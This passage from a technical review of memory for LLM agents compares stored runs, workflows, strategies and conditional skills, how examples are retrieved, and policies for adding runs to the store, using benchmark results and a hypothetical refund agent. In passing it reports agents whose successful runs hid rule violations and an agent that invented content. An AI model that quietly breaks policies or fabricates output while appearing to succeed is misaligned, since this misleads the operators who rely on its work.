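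They also turned workflows into functions that the agent could call in a single step. These functions caused trouble in flight booking. After someone types "New York", a site often lists nearby airports, but the function carries out a fixed sequence of actions, so the agent can't look at the list before the next one. The agents used such functions in only 18.5% of tasks. A shop that packaged the whole lamp refund as one function would have the same problem at step 3, where the agent has to wait for the photo and look at it.

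### Strategies from successes and failures

ReasoningBank stores text that is further removed from the run. After the model judge has given its verdict, Ouyang and colleagues use one of two instructions. For a success, the model has to analyse why the run worked and summarise strategies that could transfer to other tasks. For a failure, it has to reflect on the causes and write down how to prevent them. It may write at most three items per run, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the content. An item from the lamp run might look like this:

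```
Title: Compare the price with the proof limit
Description: Some refunds need proof once the price passes a limit.
Content: After reading the refund rule, compare the item's price with any
    limit in it. Collect the required proof before calling the payment tool.
```

The €50 figure is missing because the format favours strategies that are not tied to one website or request. The program stores the items with the original request and the full run. When a new task arrives, the program finds the most similar earlier request and adds the titles and contents of that run's items to the agent's instructions. The agent must then discuss at each step whether to use them.

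For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues also implemented Synapse, which stores full runs, and AWM. All three methods used the same retrieval and simply added new entries to the store, so they differed only in what they extracted from a run. The success rates on 684 WebArena tasks, in per cent, were:

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
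| Full runs (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Workflows (AWM) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Strategies (ReasoningBank) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

Strategies also helped on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 54.0% without memory, 53.4% with full runs and 57.4% with strategies.

Some of this advantage comes from the failed runs, which the other two methods did not use. When all three methods learned only from successes, strategies beat full runs on the shopping tasks by about six percentage points but beat workflows by just two, or four tasks out of 187. Workflows also improved performance far less here than in the original AWM experiments. The models were newer and probably needed less help with routines such as searching a shop.

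Full runs were the best single form in *Memp* but made little difference in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment. Differences between the benchmarks probably explain part of this. ALFWorld has six types of household task and a small set of commands, so an old run often fits a new task closely, whereas a run on a website is full of details about particular pages. The runs also differed in quality. *Memp* started from reference runs, while Ouyang and colleagues used the agent's own runs and a model that sometimes made mistakes to judge them.

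### Skills with conditions attached

A workflow describes what to do but may leave open when to start and when to stop. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProcMEM*, make both explicit. Their skills are short texts with an activation condition, an execution procedure and a termination condition. For the shop, a skill could look like this:

```
Activation:   A customer reports that an item arrived damaged.
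Execution:    Look up the order. Check the policy. Collect any required
              proof. Refund the price paid.
Termination:  The payment tool accepts the refund, or the policy rules
              it out.
```

The agent chooses a skill whose activation condition matches the situation and follows it until the termination condition holds. To improve a skill, a model reads runs that used it and attributes the outcome to one of the skill's three parts. If the refund skill had started when a customer asked about delivery, the model would suggest a narrower activation condition. The model then combines the suggestions from several runs, drops those that conflict or apply to only one run, and writes candidate versions of the skill.

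The system tests a candidate $\omega'$ on the old runs before admitting it. For each recorded action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, it compares how probable the action is with the candidate in the prompt and with the current skill $\omega$:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \omega')}{p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \omega)}$$

If $\rho_t$ is above 1, the candidate makes that action more likely. The candidate's score is the average, over the steps of the recorded runs, of

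$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the reward that followed the action minus a running average. A candidate therefore scores well if it makes the successful actions more likely. The clip function limits $\rho_t$ to a narrow range around 1, so a candidate gains nothing extra by changing the agent's behaviour drastically. The system admits only the best candidate, and only if its score is above zero. The formula comes from PPO, a common method for training models, but here it selects text and leaves the weights alone.

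Mi and colleagues tested this on Mastermind, the code-breaking game, with the small model Gemma-2-9B. The average score rose from 0.388 without skills to 0.606 with them. When every candidate skill entered the store untested, the average was 0.453. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, agents with skills succeeded 90.9% of the time, compared with 90.0% for Mi and colleagues' implementation of AWM, so the extra structure made little difference.

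MACLA, the system in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026), uses similar conditions but produces many more entries. A model divides each run into meaningful segments, such as finding an object or heating it. For each segment, it writes a goal, the conditions that must hold beforehand, an abstract sequence of actions and the conditions that should hold afterwards. The program merges the resulting procedure with an existing one if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85. MACLA reduced 2,851 ALFWorld training runs to 187 procedures, about one for every fifteen runs.

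MACLA also counts how often each procedure has succeeded ($\alpha$) and failed ($\beta$), and estimates its reliability as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When choosing a procedure, it considers this estimate along with how well the procedure fits the situation and how often it failed in similar situations. It gives extra weight to procedures with a short record so that they get tried. If no procedure scores high enough, the agent works without one.

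The agent used Llama-2-7B, an old, small model that scores zero on ALFWorld without help. With MACLA it reached 87.2% on familiar types of setting and 90.3% on new ones, where the best fine-tuned version of the same model reached 74.7%. Removing the reliability estimates lowered the score on new types to 81.2%, and removing the longer plans that combine several procedures lowered it to 78.4%.

### Episodes and reflections in Amazon's AgentCore

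AgentCore Memory, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services for companies that build agents, stores a structured account of each past case and more general lessons. *Build agents to learn from experiences using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore episodic memory* describes the process. After each exchange between the user and the agent, a model records the situation, the agent's intention, its tool calls and their arguments, the reasoning behind the calls and whether they worked. When the user has reached the goal or the conversation ends, the model combines these notes into an "episode" and adds a verdict on success, the reasons for it and insights.

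For each new episode, the system looks for similar successful ones and compares them. It then writes or updates a "reflection", which consists of the conditions where it applies, hints about what to do, and a score from 0.1 to 1.0 for how widely it seems to hold. An episode is close to an annotated full run, and a reflection is a lesson drawn from several runs.

AWS tested both on customer-service tasks sampled from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with an agent built on Claude 3.7. The agent first handled a set of earlier conversations, from which the system built the memory. It then attempted each new task four times and could search the memory with a tool. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one or at least three successes in the four attempts:

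| Memory | Retail, at least 1 | Retail, at least 3 | Airline, at least 1 | Airline, at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 42.1 | 47.0 | 24.0 |
| Episodes | 69.3 | 43.4 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| Reflections | 77.2 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 41.0 |

In retail, which is closest to the refund agent's work, reflections helped much more than episodes. AWS argues that episodes suit the airline tasks better because those tasks have strict rules and many steps. That argument depends on a difference of two percentage points in one column, and AWS does not report how many tasks it sampled. The improvement over no memory is much larger, at least for consistency in the airline tasks. Some of the successful runs may still have broken the rules, since Cao and colleagues found hidden violations on the original τ-bench.

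### Prompt length

A full run takes up far more of the prompt than a workflow or skill that a model writes from it. In Mi and colleagues' Mastermind comparison, a stored run averaged 2,675 tokens, a workflow about 600 and a skill 102. Their complete skill memory was 816 tokens long, the equivalent of eight skills.

Workflows save space only if they replace the runs. The version of AWM in that comparison also stored full runs, and it added 3,658 tokens to the prompt at each decision, compared with 2,698 for a system that retrieved only runs and 273 for skills. *Memp*'s most successful arrangement also lengthens the prompt, because it includes both the script and the run. If the agent then finishes in fewer steps, this offsets some of the added tokens.

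The number of items retrieved affects the prompt more than the size of the store. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that ReasoningBank's store grows quickly with experience, while AWM's grows only with the variety of its workflows. But by default ReasoningBank retrieves the items from only one earlier run, so a prompt contains at most three however large the store becomes.

### Transfer to new tasks and other models

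Fang and colleagues' ALFWorld results suggest that full runs generalise better than scripts. With full runs, all three models scored 2.5 to 7 percentage points higher on the test set, which was meant to measure generalisation, than on the development set, whereas with scripts they scored 2.5 to 10 points lower. Fang and colleagues nevertheless conclude the opposite, in line with the usual argument for abstraction that a general procedure fits more new tasks than a specific run does.

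Results on web tasks support abstraction more. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments on Mind2Web, the hardest condition tested the agent on websites from a different field, such as a travel site after shopping sites. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31.9% of steps right without memory, 32.4% with full runs, 30.1% with workflows and 36.6% with strategies. It almost never completed an entire task in this condition, whatever the memory.

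Agents seem to have trouble using workflows on unfamiliar sites because they follow the workflows too closely. Wang, Mao and colleagues observed that their agents chose the right element on the page more often than a baseline without workflows, but were slightly worse at choosing what to do with it. They suspect that the agents were following a workflow when the page required a different action.

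A procedure also transfers better when its variables have equivalents in the new task. Forouzandeh and colleagues report that their agent reused stored procedures in 78% of cases on familiar ALFWorld household tasks but only 51% on database queries. "Put the object in the container" works for both mugs and plates, but a query about customers' ages is of little use for an employee table with different columns. Refunds are probably more like the household tasks, because every order has a number, a price and a delivery date.

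Text written from one model's runs can help another model. When Fang and colleagues gave a memory built with GPT-4o to the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B, its completion rate on TravelPlanner rose by 5% and it needed 1.6 fewer steps. Mi and colleagues tested transfer from a small model to larger ones. They took memories built with Gemma-2-9B on Mastermind and gave them to other models:

| Memory from Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
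|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 0.613 |
| Full runs | 0.558 | 0.620 |
| Workflows (AWM) | 0.592 | 0.550 |
| Skills (ProcMEM) | 0.615 | 0.647 |

These scores are averages over 50 games. For Qwen3-32B, the gains from workflows and from skills both look larger than chance, but the difference between the two does not. For Llama-3.3-70B, none of the differences look larger than chance. The table therefore provides little evidence about which form transfers best. It suggests that a team need not discard its memory when it changes models, though it should test the old entries with the new model.

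### What a reviewer can check

All these forms are text that people can read and keep versions of, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* notes of written skills. Reading hundreds of full runs would take days. Someone at the shop could read eight skills in a few minutes and would notice if an activation condition was too broad, but text that is quick to read is not always easy to verify.

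A full run, however, shows a reviewer that the agent called `check_policy` and that the photo arrived before the payment. The lesson about the €50 limit includes no such evidence, so a reviewer who doesn't know the policy can't tell whether the lesson is right. MACLA's success counts help a little, but a procedure that often breaks a rule without consequences will also have a good record.

Some lessons also require a judgement about what the company wants. One of AWS's example reflections contains advice for handling airline customers whose tickets don't allow changes: explain the restriction and immediately search for alternatives, including separate bookings. An airline might consider this good service or an unwelcome way around its fare rules, and the reflection's confidence score can't be used to determine which.

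It therefore seems sensible to keep the source run even if only the lesson goes into prompts. ReasoningBank stores the two together, and later systems link them more systematically. However, retention rules can delete the run and keep the lesson. AWS's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* classifies reflections as procedural memory and recommends keeping them longest and setting the highest bar for deleting them. If a company deletes the source runs earlier, a reviewer who later doubts a reflection can't check it against them.

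## Choosing examples for the prompt

A store of several hundred runs doesn't fit into one prompt, so the surrounding program has to pick a few runs for each request. Most systems pick the runs whose original requests most closely resemble the new one. This takes little compute and often works well, but it can give the agent an example from a case where a different policy applied.

### Finding and placing the examples

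The program compares the embedding of the new request with those of the stored requests by cosine similarity. It then copies the runs for the $k$ most similar requests into the prompt, usually before the new request. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues' template introduces these runs with the advice "Use them as evidence; adapt to the actual observations of this task."

The best value of $k$ depends on the tasks. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, gave Ministral 3-8B, a small model, runs from a scripted expert as examples. On ALFWorld, its success rate was 4.5% without examples, 39.3% with one run, 51.0% with two and 64.2% with four. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, its success rate rose from 10.4% to 26.6% with one run and 34.7% with two, then fell to 33.6% with four. The extra runs may have been irrelevant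 or contradictory, or the model may have had trouble using the longer prompt.

The position and format of examples also affect how well an agent performs. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *SLEA-RL*, found that when retrieved text came directly before the current observation, an agent produced more malformed actions as the text grew, so they moved the text to the system instructions at the start of the prompt. But LangChain's *Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance* (2024) found that Claude 3 models improved little or not at all when examples were pasted into the system instructions as one string, though they improved a great deal when the same examples were given as separate messages. A team would have to test the layout with its own model.

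### A similar request under a different policy

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 6087 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The store holds the kettle and lamp runs from before, and a run about a juicer from a partner seller, an outside company that sells through the shop. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the new request has the embedding (3, 4, 1), its similarity with the old kettle request is

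$$\frac{3\cdot 3+4\cdot 4+1\cdot 0}{\sqrt{26}\cdot\sqrt{25}}=\frac{25}{25.5}\approx 0.98$$

and the three candidates rank as follows:

| Stored request | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Order 4471, kettle arrived cracked | (3, 4, 0) | 0.98 |
| Order 5102, lamp has a broken switch | (1, 4, 1) | 0.92 |
| Order 5530, juicer from a partner seller won't start | (0, 4, 3) | 0.75 |

With $k=2$, the agent gets the kettle and lamp runs. It then looks up the order and finds that this kettle also came from a partner seller, who has to approve any refund. Only the juicer run shows the right next step, `check_policy("partner sale")`. An agent that copies the kettle run will ask for the rule on damaged goods, get the rule for the shop's own stock, and pay €38 without approval.

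A better embedding model wouldn't help, because the customer never mentioned the seller. Setting $k$ to 3 would work here but not in a store with two hundred ordinary damage claims.

*MemComposer* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a case in which the more similar memory misses a permission issue and a less similar one leads to success. *Jetriever* (2026) gives a conversational example in which an assistant could recall a user's allergy when asked about it but didn't use it when the user wanted a recipe. Similarity search can also miss a perfect match. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation* (Fang and colleagues) notes that "I want an Amazon Prime membership" and "Sign me up for Amazon Prime" may have a similarity score below 0.85.

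The simplest remedy is a fixed filter. *LifeMem* (2026) retrieves similar runs only from the agent's current environment. The shop could similarly look up the order first, then search only stored runs with the same type of seller.

Another remedy is to let a language model choose the examples. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 ranked written lessons by the task and by the errors they addressed. For most values of $k$, its selections led to more successes than selections by embedding similarity. This method requires an extra model call per task, and the model could take the partner seller into account only if its input included the order.

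Xie and colleagues trained a separate model for the job. It reads the request and the ten most similar memories, then decides which to include and in what order. During training, the agent attempted each task several times with the chosen memories. The selector's reward was the success rate, minus penalties for choosing too many memories or answering in the wrong format. The agent itself stayed unchanged. These are the success rates on τ²-bench, in per cent, with averages over its retail, airline and telecom tasks:

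| Choice of memories | Qwen3-4B, retail | Qwen3-4B, average | Ministral-3-8B, retail | Ministral-3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 33.5 | 58.1 | 42.5 |
| Most similar | 53.7 | 44.4 | 68.1 | 56.9 |
| Trained selector | 60.0 | 50.8 | 75.0 | 63.5 |

Similarity accounts for well over half of the total gain, although Xie and colleagues favoured it by reporting the $k$ that did best on the test tasks. After training, the selector chose runs from further down the similarity ranking and included more failed ones. One failed run contained a wrong price difference but showed the exchange operation that the new task required. With this run in its prompt, the agent succeeded in four attempts out of four, compared with none without memory. Each stored run came with its outcome and a review written afterwards, so the agent had more information than the failed run alone. The order of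 the examples also mattered, as success fell by an average of 6.1 percentage points when Xie and colleagues rearranged the selector's choices by similarity or length.

### Selected runs on AppWorld

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of ways to choose full runs. It uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and other everyday tasks. Automatic tests check that the agent made the required changes and no others.

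Gupta and colleagues first built a pool of solved tasks to use as examples. GPT-4o attempted 147 tasks, each time with the most similar task solved so far as an example. Solutions that passed the tests went into the pool, and the agent retried the remaining tasks in later rounds, when it had more examples to draw on. This produced 141 successful runs.

They then compared several ways of choosing from the pool, including cosine similarity and set selection. Set selection scores the examples as a group. It matches each word of the new request with the closest word in any chosen example, so a second example raises the score only by covering what the first one misses. If a customer mentioned both a cracked kettle and a partner seller, cosine similarity might return two runs about cracked kettles, while set selection would favour one run about a kettle and one about a partner seller.

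The agent was GPT-4o, and the 168 test tasks consisted of 56 scenarios with three variants each. Reliability is the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in repeated runs, and robustness is the percentage of scenarios in which it solved all three variants:

| Examples in the prompt | Success | Reliability | Robustness | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One fixed, written by a person | 50.6 | 40.5 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
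| One random run | 58.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One run, by cosine similarity | 64.0 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| Two runs, by cosine similarity | 63.7 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 12.6 |
| Two runs, by set selection | 65.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

Set selection beat the fixed, handwritten example by 20.8 points in reliability and 23.2 in robustness. Better selection explains only part of this gain, because the two conditions also differ in the number of examples and in who produced them. Even a randomly chosen run by the agent worked better than the handwritten example. Compared with two runs chosen by cosine similarity, set selection gained 4.2 points in reliability and 9.0 in robustness (five of 56 scenarios).

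The examples helped less on a harder set of tasks with apps that don't appear in the pool. There, set selection raised success from 33.6% with the fixed example to 38.7%.

Each additional run added about 100,000 tokens per task, or roughly 8,000 tokens to each prompt over around twelve steps. Using two runs instead of one increased the average cost of a task by 40%.

Gupta and colleagues also tested short excerpts. After each step, the program searched the pool for thoughts similar to the agent's latest written thought. It then added up to two excerpts to the end of the prompt, each consisting of the matching step and the one after it, and removed them after the next decision. The excerpts used few extra tokens and generally improved results, though less than full runs did. Gupta and colleagues recommend using as many full runs as possible and then adding a few excerpts. But in their own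 tests, adding excerpts didn't help when the prompt already had two well-chosen runs. Success stayed at 65.8% overall and slipped from 38.7% to 38.2% on the harder tasks. Excerpts look more useful for an operator whose token budget doesn't allow a second full run.

### Retrieving once or at every step

A program that searches the store once can use only the customer's request. If it searches again after each step, it can also use what the agent has found out. In the second kettle case, a search after `look_up_order` would include the words "partner seller" and would probably find the juicer run.

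Wang and Jiang compared searching at each step with searching once per task, using an agent that retrieved short written lessons both in training and in use. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded in 76.3% of tasks when it searched at each step and 72.0% when it searched once. Searching at each step also did better on every type of ALFWorld task.

Ferraz and colleagues got mixed results when they retrieved full runs for a model without such training. With four runs per prompt on ALFWorld, searching at every step raised success on the easier types of task from 63.5% to 70.6% but lowered it on the harder types from 65.0% to 55.7%. They suspect the drop comes from what they call context churn, in which the agent's earlier actions remain in the prompt but the examples that led to them disappear, so later decisions depend heavily on whatever the latest search returns.

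Repeated searches also make the prompt more expensive to process. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, if everything before it is unchanged. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an account of building the general-purpose agent Manus, gives Claude Sonnet's price at the time as $3 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. At those rates, the 100,000 tokens for an extra AppWorld run cost 30 cents if new and 3 cents if cached. Replacing a run near the start of the prompt makes the model reprocess everything after it. Placing excerpts at the end avoids most of this cost.

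The shop probably needs to search for examples only once, after the order lookup, rather than at every step. That search would account for the partner seller, and the examples could then stay in the prompt until the refund is settled.

### Tool choice, argument format and habits

Examples can change which tools an agent uses. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, tested models that had to choose between searching its documentation and its blog. When asked for case studies of agents on a coding benchmark, a model without examples searched only the documentation, while a model with examples also searched the blog, where most case studies are. Across the test, Claude 3 Sonnet made 16% of the expected tool calls correctly without examples and 52% with the three examples most similar to the request.

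Examples also show a model how to format arguments. A tool's formal definition may require a date to be text without specifying whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that lets developers attach sample calls to a tool's definition. In its example, three sample calls to a support-ticket tool show how to write dates and user numbers, and that a critical bug needs full contact details while a routine internal task needs only a title. Anthropic reports that such samples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in internal testing, but gives no details of the test.

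Sample calls are far shorter than runs. LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to different models, estimates 20 to 50 tokens for a simple sample and 100 to 200 for a complex one. For the refund agent, a few samples in the definition of `check_policy` could supply the exact wording the tool accepts. The stored runs would then only need to show which policy to check and when to pay.

Examples also influence the agent's habits, such as whether it relies on a tool's result or on its own knowledge. LangChain tested this with arithmetic tools that deliberately gave unusual answers. When a tool returned −100 as the negation of −100, one model ignored the result and answered 100. Some of the prompt examples showed such a mistake followed by the user's correction. Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 11% to 75% when the prompt included three examples as separate messages.

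These were 2024 models, and the OpenAI models in the same tests gained little or nothing. In its current guide to tool calls, OpenAI recommends examples for recurring failures but warns that they may make reasoning models perform worse. This warning fits later findings that some strong models do worse with memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, a clear description of the tool is more important than examples.

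### Repetition and the warning from Manus

Experience-following, the tendency to reproduce a retrieved example's output, becomes a problem when all the examples look alike. If every example in the refund agent's prompt ends with `issue_refund`, the agent tends to issue a refund even when it should refuse the request.

Ji warns agent developers not to get "few-shotted". When Manus reviewed a batch of twenty résumés, it often repeated similar actions because the prompt was full of them. As a result, it overgeneralised and sometimes invented content. Its developers responded by introducing small variations, such as different templates for recording actions, alternative phrasing, and slight changes in order or formatting.

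Ji reports practical experience rather than a controlled test, gives no error rates with and without the variations, and says that none of the lessons are "universal truth". The résumé example also concerns actions from the current run, whereas retrieved examples come from earlier runs.

There is controlled evidence for the repetition, but not for the remedy. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested agents in eight simulated environments. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its complete history in the prompt and 68.9 when the program periodically deleted all but the most recent exchange. With the same change, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 64.6 to 71.1. Measurements inside the models showed that each new response drew heavily on the words at the same position in earlier responses, as expected if the model was copying their structure. Deleting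 the history also shortens the prompt, so the scores alone can't separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

Telling the model that it is repeating itself doesn't always help. In 69.8% of programming tasks in *DeLoop* (2026), Qwen3-8B proposed a tool call that it had already made. The share was 71.3% when the program blocked such calls and returned the earlier result. Ji recommends leaving failed actions in the prompt so the model can learn from them, but *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a call immediately after seeing it fail.

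Varying the format of tool calls would be risky for the refund agent, because the tools need exact arguments. Varying the cases seems safer. A prompt with one refund, one request for a photo and one refusal shows the agent three different outcomes and keeps the calls accurate.

### Training a model to use retrieved examples

Most agents in these experiments had no special training in using old runs. Ferraz and colleagues tested whether such training helps, and whether the skill carries over to new kinds of task. They fine-tuned models on the easier task types of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. In one version, every training prompt also contained two retrieved runs. The models then attempted harder types that they had not seen in training, such as heating an object after practising only with cleaning. Success rates on the unseen types,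 in per cent, were:

| Method | ALFWorld, Ministral 3-8B | ALFWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B | ScienceWorld, Ministral 3-8B | ScienceWorld, Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved runs, no training | 47.5 | 70.5 | 18.8 | 6.2 |
| Training, no retrieved runs | 34.4 | 21.3 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| Ordinary training, retrieved runs added afterwards | 67.2 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 23.4 |
| Retrieved runs during and after training | 88.5 | 90.2 | 42.2 | 29.7 |

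The skill transferred strongly to unseen household tasks and less well to unseen science tasks. The smallest model, Gemma 3-4B, reached 73.8% on ALFWorld's unseen task types but did not improve on ScienceWorld's.

This transfer depended on the contents of the store, which held expert runs of the unseen task types in these tests. With an empty store, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared on ALFWorld. Failed runs could also help. Without examples, Ministral failed all 61 unseen household tasks it attempted. With those failures in its prompt, the model trained on retrieved runs did substantially better on a second attempt. On ScienceWorld, however, putting the model's own first attempts in its prompt made its results worse. Ferraz and colleagues trained and tested within the same environment, so they did not test whether a model trained on household runs would make better use of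 refund runs.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarness*, trained a model to check a retrieved lesson before acting on it. The agent compares the situation in which it learned the lesson, which is stored with it, with the current one, then rewrites the lesson to fit or rejects it. The main training included no examples of good rewriting. It rewarded success at the task, with a small bonus for following the required format. The resulting agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded in 85.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 75.6% of WebShop tasks. The same kind of training without memory gave 76.4% and 66.1%, and versions that inserted retrieved text unchanged did worse than having no memory. Wu and colleagues also report that the agent coped well with conditions outside its training data. In the second kettle case, an agent making this kind of check would compare an order for the shop's own stock with one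 from a partner seller, and could drop the old example before paying.

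## Adding, scoring and deleting stored examples

A selector can only choose among the runs in the store, so its choices depend heavily on which runs the program adds and which it later deletes. The simplest policy is to let the store grow. In studies of agents built on GPT-4o-mini, Sarukkai and colleagues found that growth helped on all three of their benchmarks, while Xiong and colleagues found that it clearly harmed two of their three agents. Most of this difference comes from which runs each study allowed into the store.

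### Four admission policies

Xiong and colleagues' health-records agent writes code to answer 2,392 questions from clinicians. Their driving agent predicts a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 traffic situations, and succeeds if the predicted path stays close enough to the correct one. Their network agent identifies the type of attack in 1,200 cases.

Each agent began with a small store, which held 180 records for the driving agent and 100 for the others, and worked through its tasks in sequence under one of four policies:

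- Fixed memory never adds anything.
- "Add all" stores every finished run.
- Coarse selection stores a run if a language model approves it.
- Strict selection stores a run if its result matches the known correct answer. Xiong and colleagues call this human evaluation, but a program did the comparison.

The table gives the success rate in per cent, with the final number of stored records in brackets:

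| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Add all | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Model judge | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Strict selection | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

Strict selection did best for every agent, and on the driving task its success rate kept rising as the agent worked. With "add all", success rates stayed flat or fell. On the network task, the top three results are too close to tell apart with only 1,200 cases.

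The model judge almost doubled the health agent's accuracy, but the driving agent did worse with it than it would have done by storing nothing new. The health agent improved even though its judge, which was only the agent's own signal that it considered the task complete, appears to have been very lenient. The agent added about 1,780 records but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the added records had a wrong answer. The same calculation gives at least 24% for the driving agent.

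The share of wrong records therefore can't explain the difference by itself. Part of the reason may be that the driving agent sees only one example per prompt, so it has no others to offset a bad one, while the health agent sees four. A program that returns the wrong answer may also show how to query the right tables. The driving agent's fixed store was already good, with correct paths, so mediocre additions could easily make it worse.

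### Experience-following and error propagation

Xiong and colleagues tested how closely agents copy by comparing each task with the record the program had retrieved for it. Input similarity is how alike the two requests are, and output similarity is how alike the results are. For the health agent, they measured output similarity by running a plagiarism detector on the old and new code. As the stores grew, the agents found closer matches, and their outputs became more like the retrieved ones. Xiong and colleagues use this link between input and output similarity as evidence for experience-following. The driving agent showed the same pattern with either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 as its backbone model.

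The plots behind this result show running averages over the whole sequence of tasks. Two averages that both rise as a store fills will look related even if neither affects the other. The appendix also describes the driving agent's output similarity as a comparison with the correct path, which would make it partly a measure of accuracy. The general tendency is still plausible, given how examples work in a prompt.

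If the retrieved record is wrong, an agent with this tendency repeats the mistake, and the new run can enter the store and mislead later runs. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. They measured it on the driving agent by rerunning each policy with the correct path replacing the agent's own in the same retrieved records. The agents with uncorrected records did worse from the start. Under the "add all" and model-judge policies, the gap widened as the agent completed more tasks. Under strict selection it narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones.

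Bad examples also hurt performance without such feedback. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's initial records and then kept the store fixed, the agent's success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

### Storing only verified successes

In Sarukkai and colleagues' basic method, the agent works through training tasks, and the program adds each run that the benchmark reports as a success. They leave out failed runs because of the problem of credit assignment. After training, they freeze the store and test the agent on separate tasks. These are the average success rates over five repetitions, in per cent:

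| Store | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| All successful runs added | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| With selection among parallel stores | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| With selection of individual runs | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| With both kinds of selection | 93 | 82 | 69 |

On ALFWorld, the 16-point gain in the second row is about as large as the gain from switching to a better model, GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only the human examples. It is also comparable to the gain from letting the original agent try each task two or three times and counting the best attempt. But most of the gain came from the first 100 training tasks, after which the agent scored 84%. The next 3,400 tasks added only five points.

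Sarukkai and colleagues' "naive" accumulation is different from the "naive memory growth" that Xiong and colleagues compare their own method with. In Sarukkai and colleagues' experiments, the benchmark has already rejected every failed run, so their naive policy corresponds to Xiong and colleagues' strict selection. This policy beat a fixed store by 4 to 16 points in Sarukkai and colleagues' study and by 3 to 22 points in Xiong and colleagues' study. Only Xiong and colleagues tested what happens when failed runs are stored as well.

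*Remember Me, Refine Me* describes a third system, which stores written lessons instead of runs. On 150 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of tool calls, an agent using the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.3% of attempts without memory, 40.8% when it kept adding lessons from all its new runs, and 44.3% when it added lessons only from successful runs. These results also suggest that a growing store helps if something reliable separates successes from failures, and that otherwise it may do nothing or make the agent worse. A shop that stores every refund run its own model approves is closer to the "model judge" row than to the strict row.

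### Selecting among parallel stores

Sarukkai and colleagues tried two remedies for the differences in quality between stores built in the same way. One of them treats the store as a unit:

1. Five copies of the agent start with the same human examples, each with its own store.
2. All five attempt the same training tasks, and each adds its own successes.
3. After 10, 20, 40, 80 tasks and so on, the program compares their success rates since the last checkpoint.
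4. It deletes the worst store and replaces it with a copy of the best.

Copying the whole store preserves its combination of examples. The rationale is that a store's value depends partly on how its examples work together, for example on how many kinds of task they cover.

The comparison is unreliable at first. If an agent succeeds 73% of the time, its measured success rate over ten tasks has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the first replacements are close to random. Sarukkai and colleagues saw performance dip while the stores were small. By the end of training, the method had added two points on ALFWorld and nothing on the other benchmarks.

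It also requires five times as many training runs, which a shop could carry out only in a test environment.

### A value for each example

Sarukkai and colleagues' other remedy scores individual runs. For a stored run $\tau$, they calculate

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i \, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

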